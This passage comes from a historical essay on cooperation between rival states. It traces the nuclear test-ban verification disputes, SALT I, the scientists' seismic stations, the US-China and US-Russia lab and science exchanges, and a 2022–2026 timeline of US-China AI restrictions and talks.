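In July 1957, 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had prompted the meeting with a manifesto two years earlier. Later Pugwash conferences became an informal channel between East and West. Members take part as individuals and do not represent their governments, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*.

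The American and Soviet governments arranged the first technical talks on a test ban themselves. American officials wanted a way to detect cheating before they agreed to a ban, while Soviet officials wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the practical details so that a treaty could take effect soon after it was signed. Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic but accepted the proposal a month later.

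Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect violations of a test ban. Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years. Up to this point, technical cooperation had come before political cooperation, as functionalists recommend.

Underground tests were difficult to monitor. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an explosion deep in rock may leave little evidence except a tremor, and thousands of earthquakes a year produce similar ones. The Geneva experts had seismic records from only one underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). The United States carried out several more underground tests that October, and its seismologists concluded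 that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought.

American and Soviet scientists argued over the new data in late 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the dispute from the transcripts. Each delegation proposed a formula for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

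Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The logarithm is to base 10. The two delegations' formulas give the same answer at about 45 kilotons, but differ by 0.55 at 1 kiloton, where log Y is zero. The gap matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton test. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet delegation eventually put it at 3,000.

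The Soviet scientists had left out the smaller explosions and the readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, which they considered unreliable. The Americans accused them of discarding valid data. The Soviet scientists replied that the American seismographs distorted the signals.

The Americans also presented a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. They calculated that the cavern would weaken the signal by a factor of 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb would look like a 1-kiloton one. The Soviet scientists answered that a cavern would have no effect or might strengthen the signal.

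The scientists divided by nationality on every disputed point. Barth found no instruction to the Americans to disagree and no sign that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who wanted a test ban, defended the cavern theory even though it made a ban harder to get. The two delegations had few measurements and little trust in each other, so experts could honestly interpret the same data in ways that suited their governments.

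### How the negotiators avoided inspections

If instruments could not identify a tremor, inspectors would have to visit the place where it occurred. American officials wanted enough visits to deter cheating, and Soviet officials regarded the visits as spying. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of Kennedy's arms policy, record how the two positions changed:

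| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | More than zero, number unsettled | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Still wanted some | None |

The figures for December 1962 come from a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

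By early 1963 the American and Soviet positions differed by only four or five inspections a year. But the two sides had not settled whether any number of inspections could make cheating risky without exposing Soviet secrets. In Fearon's model, states have little reason to bargain seriously over terms until they can solve that kind of problem.

Scientists at a Pugwash conference in September 1962 suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", as another way to check for nuclear tests. In a letter to President Kennedy, Khrushchev called their agreement an encouraging sign. But Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for the boxes to replace inspectors, and Kennedy told Khrushchev that two or three stations would be far too few.

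The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the ban. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, because each country could detect those tests from outside the other's territory. The Soviet Union had just resumed atmospheric testing and refused. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans. The two sides finished the text in ten days and signed it on 5 August (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

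The sequence is close to the best evidence that cooperation follows rivalry, because the Soviet government rejected an offer and later accepted much the same one. In late 1961 its negotiator said that the Soviet Union had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons and could not be allowed to stay ahead. After two years of heavy testing, Soviet leaders may have felt secure enough to stop.

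But the Cuban missile crisis also came between the refusal and the acceptance. In their messages at the end of the crisis, both leaders wrote of returning to arms control. Neither side had won the arms race, and both continued it underground. Kennedy promised American military leaders an extensive programme of underground tests in return for supporting the treaty. Fear of war therefore explains the treaty at least as well as a settled ranking does, and the treaty was easier to accept because it left both countries free to develop new weapons.

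The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* credits Pugwash members with a key behind-the-scenes role in drafting test-ban treaties. This is hard to check because Pugwash worked informally and many of the relevant files are still classified, as Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) point out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*. Pugwash's best-documented proposal, the black boxes, does not appear in the 1963 treaty. The seismologists may have contributed mainly by showing which kind of testing the two sides could not yet agree how to monitor.

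### Why SALT I came in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. An interim agreement, meant to last five years, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

One common explanation for the date is that the two sides had reached parity. During the Cuban crisis the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, and the Soviet Union passed that number around 1970. The other explanation is that satellites could photograph and count missile silos and submarines by then, so neither side needed inspectors. Both agreements forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and other means of checking from a distance.

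Satellites alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted a freeze on launchers in 1972 and not earlier, because the United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit since 1960. When President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers in January 1964, the Soviet Union, still far behind, refused. The timing supports the argument from parity, though not conclusively, since Johnson's plan also called for inspections.

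Satellites better explain what the agreements covered. Satellite photographs could show how many silos a country had but not how many warheads were inside each missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. The United States also led in putting several warheads on one missile and did not want to give up that lead. So the two countries were close to parity in the launchers they agreed to freeze, but not in warheads.

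Politics affected the timing too. The governments had planned to announce the talks in August 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them for more than a year.

Scientists have a stronger claim to have influenced the ABM Treaty than to have influenced the 1963 ban. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, told Johnson that missile defences saved lives and saw no reason to limit them. American scientists had been telling Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and elsewhere, that defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. Kraft and colleagues note that Matthew Evangelista's history of these contacts, *Unarmed Forces*, credits Pugwash with a part in preparing the treaty. The Soviet position moved toward the scientists' argument, but Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an expensive race in a technology where the United States was strong.

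### Listening near Semipalatinsk

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet underground tests on 6 August 1985, and Ronald Reagan declined to do the same. That autumn the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov suggested that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect explosions, saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it".

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, similarly proposed joint stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and then signed an agreement, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

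The two teams set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site. They put seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface, and recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use. These frequencies can make small tests easier to detect. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, a Soviet test of only half a kiloton is visible at higher frequencies, while the lower ones show the signal of a distant earthquake.

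Because the Soviet Union had paused its tests, the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record at first. The scientists measured background noise and used chemical explosions to find out how well the rock carried seismic waves. Wiesner had found this kind of local knowledge lacking in 1962. Soviet seismologists visited Nevada in return two years later.

A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 the United States had still not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that seismometers could measure yields accurately enough. To address these doubts, the American and Soviet governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment that year. Each exploded a bomb at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, and let the other's scientists measure the explosion.

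Both teams measured the bomb's yield in two ways, with seismic instruments and with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. The results showed that seismic measurement worked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. The two governments then ratified the treaty with both methods as means of checking compliance.

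The private scientists then tested ways of finding warheads. American negotiators had argued that only intrusive inspection could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones on ships. In July 1989 Velikhov arranged for American and Soviet scientists to take measurements on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead 70 metres away.

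### Whether the scientists moved first

The Arms Control Association credits four physicists, Cochran, Velikhov, Frank von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, with breaking the deadlock over verification. Three of the four wrote the 2026 account of these events, so they had a personal interest in the story. But the dates partly support their account, because foreign scientists were working near a Soviet test site two years before the official experiment.

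Reagan had already proposed in 1984 that experts from each country visit the other's test site to measure yields directly, and the American government favoured the cable method. The private project showed that Soviet leaders would admit foreigners with instruments. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same, but Congress did not enact a testing moratorium until 1992.

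Velikhov was also much closer to power than an ordinary researcher. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, recalls that Gorbachev listened to the Soviet scientists. Von Hippel adds that Americans who dealt with Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 did not know he was one of Gorbachev's advisers. A 1989 article in *Physics Today* compares independent scientists to scouts who explore ground that government experts can later occupy.

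The comparison fits the American scientists well, because they acted ahead of a government that did not want a test ban. The Soviet scientists, however, had their leader's support and often acted on his behalf. American and Soviet physicists had discussed arms control for years before 1985, but they could not set up stations in Kazakhstan until Gorbachev came to power. The official experiment probably happened sooner because the scientists had a workable method ready for leaders who wanted an agreement.

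### The weapons laboratories after the Cold War

When the Soviet Union dissolved, American officials worried that its successors would lose control of warheads and nuclear material. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories began visiting their Russian counterparts in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security, under which the laboratories shared unclassified research on preventing accidents and theft. The laboratories also studied how to confirm, without revealing a warhead's design, that a country had dismantled it. The agreement lapsed in 2005.

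Contacts with China's weapons scientists started earlier but went less far. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, traces them to Chinese visits to American laboratories in the 1970s (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos until 1979, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen in 1982 and returned with a request for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from setting off a warhead. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

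Both countries used these contacts to learn about each other. Of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur in 1990, three worked in intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it. In October 1994, while Hecker was at China's main weapons institute to discuss cooperation, the institute carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling him.

In July 1994, Washington approved an exchange between the laboratories. Chinese scientists wanted to work on basic physics, and Hecker hoped to move on later to the safety of the weapons. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. Its most important achievement was a demonstration of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998.

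### The Cox Report

The exchange ended in 1999. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox had been investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories after learning that a Chinese informant had given documents to the CIA in 1995. The documents contained details of American warheads, including the submarine-launched W88. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

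Later reviews accepted part of this. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Scholars at Stanford found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. Prosecutors never charged the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the case with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for his detention.

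Hecker, who had run Los Alamos for most of the period in question, says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there. Even if some were true, that would not show that the leak came from the exchange. The Jeremiah panel noted that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable and urged a separate assessment of them. American officials and Congress instead strongly discouraged such contacts, and China broke them off.

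The two sides tried to resume the programme a few years later. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both countries. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the weapons laboratories, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". American laboratories resumed work with China's civilian nuclear institute, but the programme with its weapons scientists never recovered.

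### When rivals can share safety technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, offers an explanation for such differences in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). A country may want its rival's weapons to be safe, since an accident or an unauthorised launch could harm both. But sharing a safety technology may also reveal how its own weapons work. According to Ding, the difficulty depends on how complex the technology is:

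1. If the technology is simple, a general description may be enough. The rival can build its own version, and the two sides need little trust.
2. If it is complex, a description leaves out too much. Engineers need tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by working together, and conveying it may expose sensitive details.
3. Cooperation on complex technologies therefore requires trust between the two countries' technical communities, which takes time to build.

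The electronic locks fit the first step. In the early 1960s, when the two countries' weapons designers had almost no contact, American officials let the Soviet Union know the general idea of such locks, hoping it would adopt something similar. The Russian programme fits the other two steps, because the laboratories built personal ties before they began working on warhead safety.

The locks also help explain why the United States later refused to advise China. By the 1980s they were more sophisticated and built more deeply into the warhead, so useful advice would have revealed more about the warhead's design. The legal reason officials gave seems weaker, since the treaty is mainly meant to stop countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, and China had had them since 1964.

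Ding's account has more difficulty explaining the Chinese exchange. Hecker describes candid discussions and growing friendships among the scientists, yet the programme stayed narrow. Officials in Washington limited it before the Cox Report because they feared espionage and suspected China of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. Trust between scientists may be necessary, but it cannot replace trust between governments. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, but it does not add that governments must trust each other too.

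Two other differences between Russia and China matter at least as much as trust. The Cold War with Russia was over, and the Soviet collapse had created an urgent danger that Hecker expected to find in China but did not. Russia also knew more about nuclear weapons than China did. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists could deal with each other as peers. China had carried out about 45, and Hecker acknowledged that it would have more to learn.

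The American lead over China in weapons science was large and both sides recognised it, but many officials in Washington saw it as a reason to share less. This is a problem for the claim that a clear lead makes cooperation easier. China's weapons institute had begun working with Russian ones in 1992, on topics closer to weapons research than any the Americans had allowed, and that cooperation was still going on in 2020.

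## Scientific ties with China and Russia, 1979 to 2026

Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists ended after the Cox Report of 1999, but civilian cooperation between the two countries was far larger and kept growing for almost two decades. By the 2010s each country was the other's largest research partner. Their present rivalry developed after this cooperation, but it is much harder to say whether the cooperation affected it.

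### An opening against the Soviet Union

Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 had reopened contact between the United States and China, but the two countries still had no diplomatic relations when President Jimmy Carter sent his science adviser, Frank Press, to China in July 1978. About fifty Chinese scholars arrived in the United States that December, a few days before diplomatic relations began on 1 January 1979. On 31 January, Carter and the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, signed the Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, the first major agreement between the two governments.

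According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreement was part of an American strategy to counter Soviet influence by building ties with China. The two countries were therefore cooperating partly because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. China was also far behind in science, so American officials had little reason to worry about relative gains, and a stronger China was one of their aims.

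The agreement did not require either side to do any particular research. Agencies set their own terms under it, eventually signing about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. The agreement ran for five years at a time, so either government could leave easily. In one of the best-known joint projects, health researchers in the 1990s followed almost 250,000 Chinese women and found that folic acid, taken around the time of conception, prevented many serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

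Students probably carried more knowledge than official projects did, and most of them went from China to the United States. In 2023, about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, a quarter of all foreign graduate students there, while only 469 American students were in China.

### The China Initiative

Relations worsened from about 2016, when Donald Trump campaigned for president partly on the claim that China was an enemy. In August 2018 the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for foreign money their scientists had not disclosed. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also targeted university researchers.

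The China Initiative and the NIH investigations directly involved few people. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) puts the China Initiative at 77 cases. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NIH investigations had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that 90% of the cases concerned links with China. But many more people were afraid, and *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) finds that a majority of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States felt a chilling effect.

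The government had real espionage to worry about, but the Justice Department's China Initiative found little of it in universities. Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* journals and was speaking for researchers, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that there was very little evidence, if any, of scientists passing trade secrets to China. Prosecutors had already dropped several cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

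China was also restricting scientific cooperation. In 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, and in 2020 it stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals. A 2021 law on data security made it harder for foreign partners to obtain Chinese data.

### What the renewed agreement leaves out

The science agreement was due to expire on 27 August 2023. The two governments extended it twice, by six months each time, while they negotiated, and it lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December they signed a protocol that renewed it for five years from the date it had lapsed.

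The new version covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, names artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing among the excluded fields, and says climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality are still covered. An American official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the two governments would share. The protocol also adds provisions on researchers' safety and on each side's access to the other's data.

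In Fearon's terms, the negotiators kept subjects in which neither side could gain much by cheating. They reached terms within sixteen months of the original expiry date, but only by leaving out the fields in which the two countries compete hardest. The agreement governs cooperation between government agencies, so American and Chinese university researchers can still write papers together in the excluded fields, such as AI, if export controls and their funders' rules allow it.

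The agreement is due to run until August 2029. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described scientific cooperation as continuing more selectively, avoiding sensitive research. Its examples include a classroom exchange between two high schools, which is weak evidence of scientific cooperation.

In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach wants the two governments to go much further and set up large joint projects, including in AI, that neither country could run alone. The model is the International Space Station. But its partners built it while relations were good, and Washington now tends to treat dependence on China as a danger in itself.

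### Joint papers and citations

Researchers in two countries have to work together to write a joint paper, and either government can discourage them. To cite a foreign paper, a researcher only needs to know about it. Joint papers and citations can therefore change at different times, and citations can fall in one direction without falling in the other.

Joint American-Chinese papers began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). Neither country's joint papers with Europe fell in the same way. Even after the decline, American scientists wrote more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country.

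The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall even as the number of such papers rises. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that China published about 604,000 papers in 2018, of which 464,000 had no foreign co-author. By 2025 the figures were 1.31 million and 1.08 million. Papers with foreign co-authors therefore rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18% because purely Chinese research grew faster.

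Wagner also found that the share had fallen least in dual-use fields such as computer science and engineering, by 3 to 6 percentage points, and most in fields such as psychology and nursing, by 8 to 24 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that security rules drove scientists out of sensitive subjects. But the figures combine all of China's foreign partners, so Chinese engineers may have replaced American partners with European ones.

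Three research teams have estimated the effects of the tension by comparing more exposed groups with less exposed ones, as Iaria and colleagues did. The teams are Flynn and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and, most recently, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*.

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American life scientists with co-authors in China, and 78,086 with co-authors only in other foreign countries | About 2% fewer papers and 10% fewer citations after 2018 |
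| Li and colleagues | 6,926 American scientists with co-authors in China, and 13,685 similar ones with co-authors only in other foreign countries | 17.5% less federal funding a year; 8% had stopped publishing by the end of 2021, compared with 5% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students and others, among 129,223 people starting doctorates around the world | Ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter an American programme from 2016 |
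| Flynn and colleagues | References to American and to British research in 2.1 million papers by teams in China | Share going to American research down 1.4 percentage points from 2016 |

Jia and colleagues compare the fall in citations between two groups of scientists, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations and the count falls for everybody. Between 2015–2018 and 2019–2021, the logarithm of total citations fell by 0.87 in the comparison group and by 0.96 in the group with Chinese co-authors. The difference of 0.09 is roughly a 9% loss, and controlling for scientists' earlier records raises it to about 10%.

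These are citations from anyone in the world. They may have fallen because the work got worse or because others became reluctant to cite it, and Jia and colleagues cannot tell which. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had lost access to students, laboratories and equipment in China, which suggests the research itself suffered. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, though the pandemic may explain part of it.

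Li and colleagues found that many scientists responded by changing topics. Gang Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who kept their old topics lost more federal funding than the comparison group, while those who switched did not. However, switching did not protect scientists of Asian descent or those in the most sensitive fields. Because scientists chose whether to switch, those who did may have been better placed to win grants anyway.

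Flynn and colleagues counted citations between China and the United States. Chinese teams cited American research less, especially recent and highly cited work, but American teams cited Chinese research about as much as before. The American share of Chinese teams' references fell by about 6.5% of its usual level. That is far less than in the First World War and the boycott after it, when the share of references going to enemy research roughly halved.

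It is less clear that the tension caused all of this change. Flynn and colleagues date its start to 2016, two years before the main American measures, and attribute the early effects to hostile rhetoric. But most students who began doctorates in the autumn of 2016 had chosen a university by that spring, and many papers published that year were written even earlier. Something else may have started the decline before politics made it worse.

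The effects on output also raise doubts about whether the American measures protected the country's lead. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive, while researchers in China who had relied on American work showed no clear decline by 2019. Jia and colleagues found that the fields the investigations hit hardest grew more slowly in both countries, which suggests that both were harmed, but this is only a correlation across fields.

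### Joint research in AI

The number of joint American and Chinese papers on AI rose between 2000 and 2021, but *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found that it rose more slowly than the two countries' output would predict. The study used almost 2 million AI papers and compared the real number of joint papers between two countries with the average in random versions of the world's collaboration network. Each country kept roughly its real number of partners and joint papers in these random networks. American and Chinese researchers wrote fewer papers together and cited each other less than expected, and both gaps had been widening since the 2000s.

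This was long before the China Initiative, so scientists may have drifted apart before their governments did. But Gallo and colleagues also found that the largest producers of AI research were mostly moving apart from one another, including the leading EU countries, which are not rivals in the same sense. Large research communities may simply need each other less.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. Its figures stop at 2022, and those of Gallo and colleagues stop at 2021, so neither study covers the years when competition over AI became most intense.

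### Whether papers or politics moved first

A direct test would ask whether changes in joint research help to predict later changes in diplomatic relations, or the other way round. In its simplest form it would estimate

R(t) = a + b·R(t − 1) + c·J(t − 1) + error

where R(t) is a score for relations between two countries in year t and J(t) is the number of papers they write together. If c is clearly above zero, past joint papers help to predict relations even after allowing for past relations. Swapping R and J tests the opposite order. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, although it can only show that one thing helps to predict another.

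Nobody appears to have published a convincing test of this kind. In *Network Evolution and National Interests*, Wagner and Cai (2026) use the method for a different question, whether China's share of international papers predicted the later shape of the world's research network. They call the link between that network and geopolitics "understudied and undertheorized". Their data also cover only 24 years, so with six years of lags, the most they allow, a model of two series has to estimate 13 numbers from 18 usable years.

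The data for a better test exist. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) uses events between pairs of countries to score their relations, then uses the scores to study trade. UN votes, the usual substitute, are a poor measure of bilateral relations, because their correlation with the event scores has averaged only 0.06 since the 1960s. Researchers have also compiled a dataset of more than 1,138 bilateral science agreements from 1937 to 2020. Nicolas Rüffin, writing about these data, leaves open whether the agreements affect who works with whom.

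Timing would still be a problem because a paper can appear up to five years after the work began. If scientists stopped taking on new joint projects in 2016, the number of joint papers might not fall until 2019, and anyone relying on publication dates would wrongly conclude that the politics of 2018 came first.

In most of the indirect evidence, scientific cooperation follows politics. Cai, Liu and Wang (2025) compared countries whose citizens gained visa-free entry to China at different times from 2023, and found that Chinese scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues after the change. South Africa signed many science agreements after apartheid ended. But research does not always follow politics closely. American and Chinese scientists wrote more papers together on COVID-19 while their governments were blaming each other for the pandemic.

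### Russia after February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought a much faster break. Within days, German research organisations froze official cooperation with Russia, and MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech, a university near Moscow that it had helped found. A German team switched off its X-ray telescope aboard a Russian spacecraft. The federation of European academies suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

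CERN moved more slowly. Its council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and barred new collaborations with Russian institutes, but let the existing cooperation agreement run until it expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes could then no longer take part in CERN's work. CERN kept a separate agreement with its old rival, the institute at Dubna, which is in Russia but formally an international organisation.

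Some institutions went further and banned joint papers or attendance at the same conferences. Albrecht, Ali and colleagues (2023), many of them physicists connected with CERN and its German counterpart DESY, objected in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* that such bans abandoned a long tradition of using basic research to promote peace. Some colleagues who agreed with them thought it unwise to sign the paper.

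The argument over a general ban on Russian scientists resembled the one over the boycott of German science after 1918. In March 2022 the heads of more than 200 Russian universities signed a letter supporting the war, much as German professors had done in 1914. But thousands of Russian scientists signed a letter against it, and a general ban would have punished them too. The International Science Council kept the Russian academy as a member, although a predecessor of the council had excluded Germany in 1919.

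Individual scientists kept working together far more than the official breaks would suggest. *Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners* (2026) finds that collaboration with Russia grew stronger after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and weakened only marginally after 2022. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026), which covers nine western EU members, finds little change overall between 2021 and 2024. The largest fall was in physics and astronomy, where the rate of joint work involving Russia and at least one other foreign country dropped from 16.9% to 14.8%. The rate rose slightly in medicine.

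Both studies probably understate the damage. Many papers published in 2023 report work that began before the invasion, and the effects of CERN's decision would show up only after 2024. A collaboration rate can also hold steady while the number of papers falls. Even so, the studies' findings contrast sharply with the official breaks. Governments and laboratories can cancel an agreement or close a facility much more easily than they can stop two people who already know each other from finishing a paper.

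CERN could end its partnership with Russia because, unlike the Space Station's partners, it could replace Russian staff and equipment, though at some cost. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), which follows Russian and Ukrainian scholars from 2013 to 2023, describes a shift in scientific ties toward East Asia, mainly China, and closer ties with several European countries among scholars who stayed in Ukraine.

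### Did cooperation slow the rivalry or help create a rival?

Defenders of cooperation with China can point to benefits for both countries. A State Department report to Congress concluded that joint projects had sped up American science and directly helped American agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US-China Scientific Cooperation “Mutually Beneficial”*. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* adds that working with Chinese scientists helps the United States understand what is happening in China's laboratories.

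Scientific ties benefited both countries but did not prevent their rivalry, since relations deteriorated when the ties were at their closest. The ties may have softened the rivalry in places. Faculty at Stanford, Yale, Princeton and other universities, many of whom had Chinese colleagues or students, protested against the China Initiative before the Justice Department ended it. Supporters of the science agreement also helped to preserve it in a narrower form. These effects are modest, and nobody can observe how relations would have developed without forty years of contact.

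Critics argue that the United States trained its own competitor. China ranked seventh in research spending in 1991 among the countries the OECD tracks, and second by 2021. In 2017 American officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. Some American companies complained that a joint clean energy centre founded in 2009 had helped China get ahead in electric cars.

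Cooperation surely helped China, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. Four hundred patents are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands that China's patent office was granting every year by 2017. China also learned from Japan and Europe and spent heavily on its own laboratories. The United States kept many of the people it trained. In Flynn and colleagues' data, 83% of the jobs that Chinese doctoral graduates of American universities took in 2012 were in the United States.

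A country can also become a stronger competitor without becoming a rival. Japan and West Germany caught up with the United States in many industries after 1945 with substantial American help, and Americans complained bitterly about Japanese competition in the 1980s. But both countries remained allies, so their gains did not threaten American security the way China's now seem to.

The critics have a stronger case about the original bargain. In 1979 the United States strengthened China because both countries feared the Soviet Union. That reason disappeared in 1991, but China kept the knowledge it had gained. This resembles Powell's problem of shifting power, since Deng could not have bound his successors to use their new abilities in ways that suited Washington. In the 1980s and 1990s, American officials adopted the new aim of drawing China into the international system and influencing how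 it developed. Scientific exchange could help draw China in, but there is little evidence that it gave the United States much influence over China's political course.

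## Cooperation and rivalry over AI, 2022 to 2026

When the United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they left out AI. The two governments have discussed AI in separate talks, mainly as a source of accidents and misuse. Meanwhile, each has tried to keep some of its AI technology from the other.

| Date | Restrictions and accusations | Contacts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US limits sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them | |
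| October–November 2023 | US tightens the chip controls (17 October) | Scientists' dialogues begin; Bletchley Declaration (1 November) |
| May 2024 | US revokes some licences to supply the Chinese company Huawei (7 May) | Talks in Geneva (14 May) |
| November–December 2024 | US extends controls to advanced memory chips (2 December) | Statement on nuclear weapons (16 November) |
| February 2026 | | UN appoints a scientific panel on AI |
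| May–June 2026 | US briefly bars foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models (June) | Leaders agree in Beijing to start a dialogue (May) |
| September 2026 | US accuses Chinese companies of copying American models (8 September) | Dialogue and incident channel (23–25 September) |
| October 2026 | China proposes export controls on AI technologies (16 October) | |
| November 2026 | US restricts the renting of advanced chips abroad (16 November) | Leaders meet in Shenzhen (19 November) |

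### What each country withholds

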